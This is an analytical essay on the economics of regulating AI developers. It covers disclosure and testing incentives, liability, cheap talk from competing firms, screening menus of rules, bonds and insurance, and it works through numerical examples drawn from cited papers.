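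Steven Shavell reached a more favourable view of disclosure duties in 1994. In his model, the cost of acquiring information differs between sellers, so some stay ignorant, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is ignorant or hiding bad news. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers have too much reason to acquire information, because they can profit from good news and withhold bad news. A disclosure duty corrects this. For example, suppose 30% of developers test their models to win a few extra customers, and the regulator approves every developer regardless. Their tests cost money without changing any decision about release.

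In Shavell's model, buyers suffer from poor quality themselves and pay less when they expect it, so a seller under a disclosure duty receives the full value of what its tests reveal. In the base example, the loss of 30 falls on society and does not reduce the developer's revenue. At a prior of 0.9, a test saves society 3 on average but costs the developer 1 plus the price of the test. If most of the harm from an AI model would fall on people who never bought it, too little testing is a more relevant concern than too much.

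The direct remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Society then gets 9, and the developer keeps 9 minus the cost of the test. But the developer may still choose how thorough the test is. A weak test that catches only half of all unsafe models would give it expected revenue of 9.5, and society would get 9 − 0.05 × 30 = 7.5. Developers therefore prefer weak tests to strong ones, so a testing requirement has to specify what the test must cover and how thorough it must be. Required trials before release have the same problem. A developer could also repeat a test in private until it got a favorable result.

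Liability can encourage testing without a requirement. Suppose a developer must pay a penalty whenever it releases an unsafe model, whether or not it knew of the danger. An untested developer faces that penalty with probability 0.1. A test that costs 1 lowers its expected income by 2 in total, so testing is worthwhile if the penalty exceeds 20. A penalty of 30, equal to society's loss, is enough for a developer that can afford it. A developer with only 15 to lose would still skip the test. A penalty that applies only to known dangers discourages testing, because a developer that never tests would never have to pay.

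### Who should look for harm

These examples treat testing as a yes-or-no choice with a fixed price. For a company racing to finish a product, the main drawback of testing may be that it takes staff and computing power away from development. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) includes this trade-off in a game between a firm and a regulator. The paper mentions OpenAI's former team on long-term risks, which never received the 20% of computing resources the company had promised it, but its theorems and numerical examples are about new products in general.

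The firm divides a fixed stock of resources between developing a product and looking for harm, which the authors call responsible innovation. If it spends a share *p* on looking, it has probability *p* of learning how harmful the product is. A larger *p* lowers its chance of completing the product. Any finding becomes public immediately, so this firm cannot hide a bad one. Neither unravelling nor Dye's problem therefore arises, and the only question is whether the firm looks.

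The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. If it knows the harm, it can either ban the product or allow it and fine the firm up to its whole profit. If it doesn't know the harm, it can investigate within a set budget, and more thorough investigations cost more. It cannot fine the firm without proof of harm, but the law may let it ban the product as a precaution.

How a firm and a regulator should divide the work of investigating a product's harm depends on which can do it with fewer resources. Figueroa and colleagues would have the regulator do most of the investigating in aerospace, where innovation needs every specialist and regulators have established ways to assess harm. They would have firms do more in digital platforms, where they judge that firms have resources to spare and regulators struggle to evaluate the product. As a product's total value rises, the firm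 should investigate less, because a failed development would waste more. The regulator should investigate most when the product's value is close to its expected harm, because new information is then most likely to change the decision.

### How efficient regulation discourages testing

Figueroa and colleagues count the firm's profit as part of social value, but the regulator in their model cares only about consumers and is therefore more cautious than an efficient decision-maker would be. They find that rules correcting this bias also leave the firm with no reason to look for harm.

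In the base example, release is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to the public, but the public suffers harm of 40 if the model is unsafe. With a prior probability of 0.6 that the model is safe, the expected harm is 16, which is more than the public's benefit of 10 but less than the total benefit of 20. The regulator therefore wants to ban a model of unknown safety even though allowing it would be efficient, and the remedy is to forbid such precautionary bans.

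Suppose the regulator's own investigation succeeds half the time. If the developer has looked and published what it found, it keeps its profit only when the model is safe, which is worth 6 on average. If it has not looked, it also keeps its profit whenever the investigation fails, so it can expect

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.

Testing would therefore lower the developer's expected profit by 2, in addition to taking resources from development. If the regulator could ban models without proof, a developer that had not tested could expect a profit of only 0.5 × 6 = 3. Testing would then raise its expected profit from 3 to 6, so it would have a reason to test unless this reduced its chance of finishing the model too much. However, the regulator would ban some models that are worth releasing when the developer's profit is counted.

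When expected harm exceeds the total benefit, as it does with a prior of 0.4 and an expected harm of 24, an efficient regulator bans a model of unknown safety. The developer would then like to prove that its model is harmless. But a regulator that cares only about the public gains 10 from discovering a harmless model, while the total gain is 20, so it investigates too little. Giving the public the developer's profit of 10, through a fine that acts as a charge for approval, corrects the regulator's incentive but leaves the developer with nothing even if it proves the model harmless.

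When expected harm is smaller than the public's benefit, as with a prior of 0.9 that the model is safe, no combination of these tools leads the developer to test the model. The regulator allows the model unless somebody finds a problem, so even a free test lowers the developer's expected revenue from 10 to 9.

Figueroa and colleagues find that the regulator investigates too much when it would be efficient to allow a product of unknown harm, because it values the fines it may collect and ignores the profit lost to a ban. Efficient rules therefore also cap the regulator's investigation budget.

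The rules can't make both sides choose efficiently, so the authors calculate the best compromise for a product with a total value of 2, half of which goes to consumers.

| Expected harm | Firm's share spent looking: efficient | Firm's share: best compromise | Regulator's chance of learning the harm: efficient | Regulator's chance: best compromise | Bans without proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
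| 1.22 | 34% | 0 | 29% | 29% | No |
| 1.49 | 40% | 0 | 44% | 44% | No |
| 1.65 | 43% | 38% | 53% | 68% | Yes |
| 2.46 | 50% | 46% | 64% | 45% | Yes |

At the two lower levels of harm, it would be efficient for the firm to test, but the drawbacks of the rules needed to make it test would outweigh the benefits. At a harm level of 1.65, it becomes worth allowing precautionary bans and keeping fines low enough that the firm still profits from revealing what it knows. At 2.46, the best compromise also has the regulator investigate less than would be efficient, so that a ban is a greater threat to the firm if it has found nothing.

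This conflict depends partly on how one defines efficiency. The regulator in the base example doesn't count the developer's profit, so it doesn't consider it wasteful to refuse a model with a 0.6 chance of being safe. By that standard, the refusal is correct and also encourages testing. Fines still create a conflict, because a regulator that used them to take the whole profit for the public would leave the developer no reason to test.

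The game would change more if the decision came before release. Figueroa and colleagues find that a firm that cannot sell anything until it has revealed the harm investigates more than is best for society. By their formula, a firm whose chance of success is proportional to its spending on development would devote half of its resources to investigation. They also consider it inefficient to put the whole burden of proof on the firm when the regulator could investigate too.

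Two other assumptions fit AI imperfectly. The first is that products are hard to change after release, as asbestos is, whereas a developer can often add safeguards to a released model. The second is a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, which the authors note may fail for technologies whose capabilities appear suddenly with scale. If firms could conceal their findings, the problem of silence would return, and the authors leave open what would happen then.

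### What competition changes

In a second version of the game, two firms compete for the whole market. A firm that diverts resources to searching for harm may lose to its rival, so each firm searches less than a monopolist would. But either firm's findings reveal the product's harm, so the two firms together can produce more information than a monopolist would.

The result depends on how much luck affects which firm wins. In the paper's numerical example, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its resources investigating the harm and therefore has a 47.5% chance of learning it. When luck matters little, two competing firms spend nothing on investigation. With a moderate amount of luck, each spends 18%, and the chance that at least one learns the harm is 33%. With more luck, each spends 29%, and the combined chance rises to 50%, slightly above the monopolist's.

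Competition seems less likely to help with frontier models. It helps only if one developer's finding settles whether its rival's product is safe, which might happen with a danger common to a whole class of models but not with a flaw specific to one company's training. If small differences in computing power decide which company leads, the firms are also closer to the case in which neither investigates. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that regulators then have to investigate for themselves.

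### Reports that leave out half the evidence

Real developers disclose some safety information but not all of it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed reports on models released mainly in 2024. They distinguish tests run before mitigation, when the model has no safety measures and answers dangerous requests, from tests run after mitigation, when the developer has trained it to refuse or added filters. Pre-mitigation tests show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, while post-mitigation tests show how well the safeguards work.

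The review found that companies rarely reported test results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google reported only results after mitigation for Gemini 1.5 and said that refusals had increased without giving a rate. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused few requests, but did not report results with the safeguards in place. Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. The review did not cover later models, so its findings may not describe current practice.

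A test by Bowen and colleagues shows what a regulator can miss if it sees only a model's knowledge or only its compliance with dangerous requests. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate each model's knowledge, and 39 dangerous open-ended requests to measure how often it complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. A regulator would have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike if it had only the knowledge scores, and o1 and Gemini alike if it had only the compliance rates. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated underlying knowledge from the released models and present the numbers as an illustration.

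When the conditions for unravelling hold, a regulator should assume that a missing result is bad. That would often be unfair here. A developer may not have run the second test, which is Dye's problem, or it may think one kind of evidence is enough. If a model cannot help build a weapon even without safeguards, the refusal rate has little bearing on whether its release is safe today. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will need working safeguards for later, more capable models, so it should measure them now. A standard report with both results would also remove the doubt about what an omission means.

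### How people use partial disclosure

Even a truthful report helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents.

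The experiment varied the number of lemons among the ten systems and how much participants could see. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw a test accuracy score. All good systems scored high, but so did a third of the lemons, so participants could be sure that a low-scoring system was a lemon but not that a high-scoring one was good. A smaller group that faced nine lemons also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

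| Lemons among ten systems | Lemons among systems with high scores | Extra coins per ten decisions from partial disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 in 6 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure didn't significantly change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. In the study's regressions, it reduced the odds that a delegating participant picked a lemon by about 91% with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. The reduction with six lemons almost offset the effect of doubling their number from three.

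Participants used the information less well than an ideal Bayesian would. They delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and 30 rounds of feedback corrected this only slightly. With full disclosure, they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than with no disclosure, but still delegated only 58% of decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons.

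The experiment had no sellers who could decide what to reveal. The labels were truthful, and participants knew how often a lemon would score high. The experiment therefore does not test whether silence unravels or whether a disclosure duty discourages testing. On those questions, Erlei and colleagues point to evidence from other markets, where unravelling is often incomplete. Makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often do not. Mandatory labels have shifted demand by making bad attributes visible. Public report cards for health care also changed how providers behaved, but led some to select their patients.

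The experiment is relevant to regulators mainly because it bears on the assumption that whoever receives the information updates correctly. A regulator has experts and more time, so it may do better than participants who earned a few cents per answer. But it also makes far fewer decisions and may not learn for years whether an approval was a mistake, whereas the participants learned the result after every round and still adjusted too little. A regulator that underestimates how many unsafe models can pass a test will approve too many of them, even if developers disclose everything they have.

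## Advice from competing developers

Test results cover only part of what a developer knows. Before opening a market to a new kind of AI, a regulator will also ask developers how harmful the technology might become and which rules would work, and nobody can check the answers. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that commits nobody and does not itself change anyone's payoff. Asking several rival developers may not help, because in one recent game competition between them often leaves the regulator knowing less.

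### How much unverifiable advice can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. They found that, in equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, never its exact value.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to equal the risk, while the developer wants them 10 points weaker. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50, so exact figures aren't credible. But the developer can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. The regulator then sets the strictness to the average risk in the reported range, which is 85 if the risk is above 70 and 35 if it is below. At a risk of 70, the developer would like 60, which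 is equally far from both. At any lower risk it prefers 35 and at any higher risk 85, so it tells the truth.

If the developer wanted safeguards 25 or more points weaker, no dividing line would work and the regulator would learn nothing. If their interests were identical, the developer could reveal everything. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that when interests are exactly opposed, talk achieves only "babbling", in which messages carry no information.

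### One incumbent and several entrants

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) uses a cheap-talk model to study a regulator that must approve or refuse an innovation. An incumbent serves the market with a product of known quality. The incumbent and several entrants have each developed a new product that they can sell only if the regulator approves the innovation. Approval also disrupts the old market, so the incumbent can't fall back on its existing product.

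The quality of each new product is an independent draw from the same distribution. The firm with the best product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that product's quality, while the other firms earn nothing. The regulator also prefers higher quality and doesn't care who supplies it, but it suffers an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough to be harmful. The firms know the quality of every product, but the regulator knows only the distribution. Each firm recommends approval or refusal, or stays silent, and then the regulator decides. The regulator can't commit to a rule in advance or pay for information, unlike the one in Baron and Myerson's game about a monopolist.

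An entrant earns nothing if the regulator refuses approval, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, even with a harmful product, and stays silent if it would lose. The regulator can infer from a recommendation that the entrant has the best new product but not whether that product is good, because each firm is equally likely to have the best product whether or not it is good.

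The incumbent has existing profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market and earn more there than it does now. The regulator can trust such a recommendation, because the winning product must then be better than the existing one. The incumbent's opposition is harder to interpret, because the new products may be bad, or one may be so good that it would drive the incumbent out.

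Callander and Li see this pattern in the history of FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster RCA told the US regulator that FM signals would interfere with AM radio and early television. The regulator couldn't test these claims but cited them when it restricted FM. The restrictions delayed the better technology by more than a decade.

### The chance of a useful recommendation

Let *F* be the probability that one firm's new product is worse than the existing product. With *n* firms, including the incumbent, all the new products are worse with probability *F*ⁿ, so at least one is better with probability 1 − *F*ⁿ. The incumbent is as likely as any other firm to have the best one. It therefore recommends approval with probability

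(1 − *F*ⁿ) / *n*.

The table shows this calculation for *F* = 0.5, an illustrative value and not an estimate for AI. The last column gives the chance that a better product exists but the incumbent advises against approval because a rival would win.

| Firms | At least one better product | Incumbent recommends approval | Better product, but no recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
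| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A single firm gives perfect advice because it is certain to win the new market and gains only when society does. With ten firms, a better product almost certainly exists, but the incumbent recommends approval only a tenth of the time.

The regulator depends on the incumbent's recommendation only if it would otherwise refuse approval. Suppose, as in the base example, that society gains 10 from a better product and loses 30 from a worse one. The approval threshold is then a 0.75 probability that the winning product is better. That probability is 0.5 with one firm, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. The regulator therefore refuses by default with one or two firms (with two it is indifferent, and Callander and Li assume that it refuses) and approves by default with three or more. If the loss were 300, it would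 approve by default only with five or more firms.

Below that point, competition makes society worse off. Society can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 with one firm but only 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 with two. In this range, a regulator that could choose the number of firms would give the incumbent a monopoly. Outsiders might suspect regulatory capture, although the regulator would be acting in the public interest.

When approval is the default, the regulator's mistake is to approve a new product that is worse than the old one. It refuses only if no entrant asks for approval. It can then infer that the incumbent would win the new market but prefers the old one, so the new product must be worse. With five firms, all the new products are worse about 3% of the time. The incumbent has the best of them in only a fifth of those cases, and the regulator approves a worse product in the rest.

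More firms reduce the overall chance of a bad outcome in this range, but a regulator can't easily attract them. Callander and Li point out that an entrant has no reason to invest unless it expects enough others to invest too, because the regulator will listen only to the incumbent if there are few entrants.

### Does the result depend on the chosen equilibrium?

The same game has other equilibria, including one in which the regulator learns everything. If there are three or more firms, they could all agree to recommend whatever is best for society. If one firm lied, its advice would differ from the rest and the regulator would ignore it, so no firm could gain by lying alone.

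Callander and Li reject this equilibrium because it requires firms to lobby for a rival's benefit even when they would lose under every policy. They assume instead that each firm recommends the policy that would earn it the most and stays silent if it has nothing to gain. This assumption seems a fair description of ordinary lobbying, but the result depends on it. A trade association or a shared scientific body might sustain more honest advice.

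The truthful equilibrium also requires firms to know the quality of each other's products, which is doubtful for AI. Callander and Li argue informally that their result would hold without this knowledge, because an incumbent unsure of winning would be even slower to recommend approval. If the firms were also unsure how harmful the innovation was, some competition could help, because an incumbent that expects to beat several rivals probably has a better product than one with no rivals.

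The models also simplify by having each firm send only one message. Aumann and Hart show that a long conversation between two parties can achieve more than a single message, even if only one of them has private information. Regulators meet developers repeatedly, but nobody appears to have worked out how repeated communication would change a game with several competing firms.

Callander and Li consider technologies that are hard to reverse once released. They exclude innovations for which firms can provide hard evidence, or that a regulator can test on a small scale or control through liability. Drugs that can be tested in trials would normally be excluded, but they note that the painkiller OxyContin passed its trials and still contributed to an epidemic of addiction, which no trial of individual patients could have shown.

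*Regulating an Innovative Industry* has not yet appeared in a journal. EconPapers' *Details about Steven Callander*, updated in November 2026, lists only the 2024 discussion paper. Its page on the research index IDEAS shows two works that cite it, a later chapter by Callander and a study of manufacturing, but neither tests the game.

### Delay, old markets and takeovers

Callander and Li propose three ways to get better advice, which they analyse mainly for a regulator that will accept no risk of harm.

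Under **delayed competition**, the regulator gives the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the innovation before letting the entrants in. The incumbent may then recommend approval even though it expects to lose the market later. Suppose it values each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's. With five years of protection, if its own new product is at least 2.4 times as profitable as its old one, the incumbent recommends an innovation that will eventually displace it. With ten years, 1.5 times is enough. This resembles a patent, except that the protection goes to the firm that would otherwise block the innovation. The regulator doesn't know the firms' profits, so it can't tell exactly how long the protection must last, and customers have to wait for the best product.

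If entrants can compete with the incumbent in the existing market before the regulator approves the innovation, the winner has something to lose and becomes the credible adviser. This works best when a firm that is good at the old product is likely to be good at the new one. Otherwise the winner, like the old incumbent, has reason to oppose an innovation that would displace it. An AI start-up might therefore gain credibility with a regulator by first succeeding with a conventional product.

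**Takeovers.** The incumbent can buy the entrant with the best product. It then wins the new market and has no reason to hide a good innovation. In the example with five firms, the chance that the incumbent recommends approval rises from 0.19 to 0.97, so the regulator approves every innovation that beats the existing product. But the entrant can't win approval alone, so in this game it sells for nothing. Few entrants would develop a product on those terms, and Callander and Li accept that entrants would need more bargaining power. The game leaves out other reasons to oppose such mergers.

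### How far the game fits frontier AI

Callander and Li present AI as a clear example of their problem, since many firms compete, policymakers know less than the firms, and some mistakes may be irreversible. They concede that it is difficult to prove AI firms have misled policymakers. As a sign that firms might be willing to do so, they cite the OpenAI board's 2023 statement that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not consistently candid". That statement concerned his communications with the board, so it is weak evidence about lobbying.

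The biggest difficulty is the assumption that a model's safety affects its developer's profit. The incumbent's advice is credible because a harmful product would earn it less than its existing one. In the base example, however, a developer earns 10 from a release whether or not the model is safe. An incumbent would then recommend an unsafe model as readily as a safe one, so the regulator could not trust any developer's advice.

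*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which business customers bear some of the costs of unsafe models, so they will pay more for access to safer ones. Competition among these customers generally increases investment in safety. A developer's advice may therefore be more reliable about faults that hurt its customers than about dangers to everyone else.

The assumption that product quality is independent across firms is also questionable. With twenty firms in the example, the chance that every new product is worse than the existing one would fall to about one in a million. But if the danger came from a capability that all frontier models share, twenty firms would be no safer than one. Callander and Li acknowledge in a footnote that such shared uncertainty could leave a risk of harm even under intense competition.

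It isn't always clear who the incumbent is, either. In one of the paper's examples, Google is the incumbent when chatbots threaten its search engine. But when a regulator considers a new generation of models, several developers already earn money from the current one. Callander and Li expect more firms to be credible in that case, but each would judge the innovation by its own prospects, so the firms' advice would be harder to combine.

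Developers can also show a regulator test results, which makes part of the problem one of verifiable disclosure rather than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two as extremes of a continuum, and much of what AI developers report falls between them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI firms might manipulate what they share, much as financial firms tend to game stress tests. Callander and Li's game therefore applies best to questions that no current test can answer, such as how a technology will affect society over many years.

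It is unclear from developers' public positions whether they lobby as the game predicts. After ChatGPT's release, Altman called for an agency to license AI systems, a proposal that Reason criticised as crony capitalism. According to The Signal (2024), OpenAI joined Google and Meta that year in lobbying against a California bill on the safety of very expensive models, while Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill.

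The version of the game with several possible rules offers one possible explanation for such differences. A trusted incumbent recommends the rule under which it would earn the most, even if another rule would let a rival offer something better. Self-interest could therefore lead a developer to favour licensing in general but oppose a particular bill. A developer could also take this position because it considered the bill badly designed. To distinguish between these motives, a regulator would need to know how each rule affects each developer's profits. Support for a rule that clearly costs a developer more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity than support for one that keeps rivals out.

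Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, is more hopeful about competition. He worries that the industry will gain enough political power to block regulation before policymakers learn what rules they need. He suggests that AI firms would be less able to act together, and might reveal private information through lobbying, if they competed in politics as well as in the market. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier result that an entrant reveals nothing about quality when it lobbies for approval. Rivals might expose each other's dangerous products if they had evidence that a regulator could check, but the chapter doesn't include a model in which they would.

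## Menus of rules that make developers reveal their risk

A regulator that cannot trust what developers say can still learn about their risk from the rules they choose. This is called screening, and its standard theory comes from monopoly regulation, where the firm hides its production costs.

### A monopolist with hidden costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how a regulator should set a firm's price when only the firm knows its costs. The regulator wants to maximise a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit. It announces a price and a subsidy for each cost the firm might report, chosen so that the firm is willing to take part (participation) and does best by reporting its true cost (incentive compatibility). They also considered a simpler strategy, in which the regulator gives the firm the whole social surplus and lets it choose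 the price. The firm would then choose the efficient price, but consumers would gain nothing.

The *revelation principle* shows that the regulator gains nothing from policies more elaborate than a menu that lists the terms for each report a firm can make. In return for an honest report, the regulator can offer each type of firm the same outcome it would get under an elaborate policy. A firm that lied would get another type's outcome, but it could already have had that outcome under the elaborate policy by acting like the other type, and it chose not to. The regulator can therefore consider only menus in which each type reports honestly, provided the regulator keeps to the terms after it learns the firm's type.

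Suppose the firm's cost per unit is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and consumers buy 10 units minus the price. For simplicity, the regulator counts only consumers' gains. If it set the price equal to the reported cost, a firm with a cost of 2 would report 4, sell 6 units and earn 2 on each, or 12 in total. Here the two conditions for an honest menu are:

- Participation: the high-cost firm's profit is at least 0.
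- Incentive compatibility: the low-cost firm's profit is at least the high-cost firm's profit plus 2 for every unit the high-cost firm sells, because that is what the low-cost firm could earn by imitating it.

The low-cost firm therefore keeps a profit, called its *information rent*, even under the best menu. The high-cost firm gets no rent, because it would lose money by claiming the lower cost. The regulator can shrink the low-cost firm's rent by making the high-cost firm sell less.

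| Menu | Firm with a cost of 2 | Firm with a cost of 4 | Consumers' average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price equals reported cost | Price 2, subsidy 12, profit 12 | Price 4, profit 0 | 19 |
| Best menu | Price 2, subsidy 8, profit 8 | Price 6, fee 8, profit 0 | 20 |

With full information, consumers would gain 25. The best menu sets an inefficient price of 6 for the high-cost firm because this saves 4 in subsidy whenever the firm has low costs.

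Some regulators can neither pay subsidies nor collect fees. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find conditions under which a price cap is the best policy for such regulators. In the example, a cap of 4 gives consumers 18, compared with about 6 if the firm chose its own price. One rule for both types can thus achieve most of what the best menu does.

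### Fryer's two tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applies this theory to AI. He calls the existing rules fragmented and largely incoherent. His examples include New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier AI to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the EU's AI Act, which sets fines of up to 7% of global revenue. *WSJ Opinion*, a reader's summary of the article, explains that such rules fail to screen firms because uniform duties produce paperwork from every firm without revealing which ones are risky.

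Fryer also reports harm from regulation. He says he is working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms were better than people at choosing on merit. He does not name the companies, and the example concerns liability for discrimination rather than a duty to report. If fear of liability makes firms drop good products, that also counts against the liability in his own proposal.

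According to the summary, the proposal gives developers a choice between two tracks. In one, a developer gives a certified auditor full access and faces lighter rules in return. In the other, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable, so it pays for any harm whether or not it was careless, and the penalty matches the cost to society. A risky developer would avoid the audited track because the auditor would expose it.

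A safe developer has little to fear from either the audit or strict liability, so it is less obvious why it would choose the audit. Suppose an incident would cost society 40, and one developer has a 5% chance of causing it and another a 20% chance. Strict liability would cost them 2 and 8 on average, respectively. The tracks separate these developers only if the audit costs the safer one less than 2, including any trade secrets it loses, and costs the riskier one more than 8. Nobody has measured these costs for AI developers.

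The summary contrasts learning from firms' choices with demanding information through audits that firms can game. But the audited track works only if the auditor is hard to fool. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, found that the best policy for regulating a monopolist combines a menu with audits. The regulator audits when the firm reports high costs and orders a refund if actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. Reporting duties can also support a menu, because a regulator can collect penalties only for harm it knows about.

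### Immediate release or repairs

A menu can offer repairs instead of an audit. Suppose developers earn 10 from a release, and each knows whether its model has a 5% or a 40% chance of causing harm. A developer may release immediately and pay a penalty *P* if harm occurs, or first spend 4 on repairs that remove the danger. The regulator can check the repairs but not the original risk.

- The lower-risk developer prefers immediate release if 0.05*P* is at most 4, so *P* is at most 80.
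- The higher-risk developer prefers repairs if 0.4*P* is at least 4, so *P* is at least 10.

Any penalty between 10 and 80 separates the types, and both still earn at least 6. The next table compares this menu with uniform rules when 60% of developers are lower-risk and both the harm and the penalty are 40. The table counts both repairs and expected harm as costs to society. The regulator in the base example ignores the developer's costs, so it would order repairs for everyone.

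| Rule | Cost per lower-risk model | Cost per higher-risk model | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate release for all, no penalty | 2 | 16 | 7.6 |
| Repairs for all | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Menu with a penalty of 40 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

The menu does as well as a regulator with full information, but it improves on a uniform rule only when harms are moderate. Fryer's case against uniform rules is therefore weakest for the most dangerous models. If an incident would cost 300, even a 5% risk would cost society 15 on average, so every developer should make the repairs and a uniform duty would be right.

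Raising the penalty from 10 to 80 cuts the lower-risk developer's earnings from 9.5 to 6, while the higher-risk developer earns 6 throughout. A penalty just above 10 therefore separates the types and gives developers the most reason to build a low-risk model.

The menu sorts developers by their beliefs about their models. With a penalty of 40, a developer makes repairs if it thinks the chance of harm is above 10%. A developer that estimates a 5% risk will therefore release its model immediately, even if the true risk is 40%. According to the summary of Fryer's article, the same difficulty arises for start-ups that are still learning about their own systems. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that simple taxes on harm also fail when beliefs differ.

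### Developers that cannot pay

Suppose a developer can pay at most 8, whatever the official penalty. A higher-risk developer then expects to pay only 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 after an immediate release, which is less than the 4 it would spend on repairs. Both types therefore release immediately, and the average cost to society rises to 7.6. Compared with requiring repairs for every model, the menu saves 1.2 per model when it works but costs an extra 3.6 when it fails, so it is better only if fewer than a quarter of higher-risk developers are unable to pay the full penalty.

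Start-ups are the clearest example of developers that couldn't pay for the harm their models might cause, but no developer could pay for a pandemic. Legal limits on fines also cap what a developer can lose. If repairs cost 1% of a developer's revenue and the largest fine is 7%, the fine justifies the repairs only if the developer's chance of paying it is above one in seven.

The regulator could respond by paying for part of the repairs. With the developer's liability limited to 8, a subsidy of 1 lowers the developer's price for repairs to 3. The higher-risk developer now chooses repairs because its expected penalty is 3.2, while the lower-risk one still chooses the penalty because it expects to pay only 0.4. The subsidy costs an average of 0.4 per model and prevents far more harm than that. But the public would be paying the developers with the riskier models, and the regulator would need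 a budget for the subsidy.

Another option is to penalise events that happen more often than serious harm, such as near misses. If 60% of higher-risk models and 10% of lower-risk ones have a near miss, a penalty of 8 costs developers an average of 4.8 for a higher-risk model and 0.8 for a lower-risk one, which is enough to separate the two groups. Developers would have a reason to hide near misses, so this remedy needs the kind of reporting duty that Fryer criticises.

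A regulator could also require a bond, a deposit that the developer makes before release and loses if harm occurs. The bond must exceed 10 to influence the higher-risk developer, so one with assets of 8 must raise the rest from investors. Larger bonds also burden lower-risk developers. If financing a bond of 40 costs 5%, the lower-risk developer pays 2 in financing and expects to lose 2 from the bond. That total equals the cost of repairs, so the developer saves nothing by releasing immediately. A bond of 12 would cost it only 1.2 in total but would cover little of the harm.

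### Insurance that does and does not inspect

Compulsory insurance spreads the penalty over many developers, so even a developer with few assets can face a penalty of 40. Ignoring expenses, an insurer that knew each developer's risk would charge lower-risk developers 2 and higher-risk developers 16. The two types would then choose different rules, as before.

An insurer that cannot see the risk has to charge everyone the same. If it charged 2, higher-risk developers would buy the insurance too and the insurer would lose money. The premium therefore rises to 4, the same as the cost of repairs. In one possible outcome, all the lower-risk developers and a quarter of the higher-risk ones buy insurance. Society's average cost is then 4, the same as if every developer made repairs, so the menu has no advantage when insurers don't inspect.

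Occasional inspection can restore a higher-risk developer's incentive to make repairs. Suppose the developer pays 16 if an inspection exposes it, which happens with probability *q*, and 2 otherwise. Its expected payment is then 2 + 14*q*. Once *q* exceeds one in seven, this is more than 4, the total cost of choosing repairs, so the developer prefers to repair.

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a similar conclusion about professional firms, such as radiology groups and auditors, that rely on AI. Some of these firms still have staff skilled enough to catch the AI's mistakes, but clients cannot tell which firms do. A firm can offer a certificate, a promise to pay damages if a mistake gets through and the client can prove it. Skilled firms expect to pay less often, so the certificate can distinguish them from unskilled ones.

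The promise is credible only up to the amount that the firm and its insurer can pay. Bauer shows that the insurer's capital widens the range of jobs over which one certificate separates the types, but only to the extent that the insurer inspects the firm. In his numerical scenario, the firm has capital of 1.2 and the insurer has 1.8. The capital that counts towards separation is 1.2 with no inspection, 2.21 if inspections reveal the firm's type 45% of the time, and 3.45 if they always do. Without inspection, extra insurance capital can move the range towards larger jobs but does not widen it.

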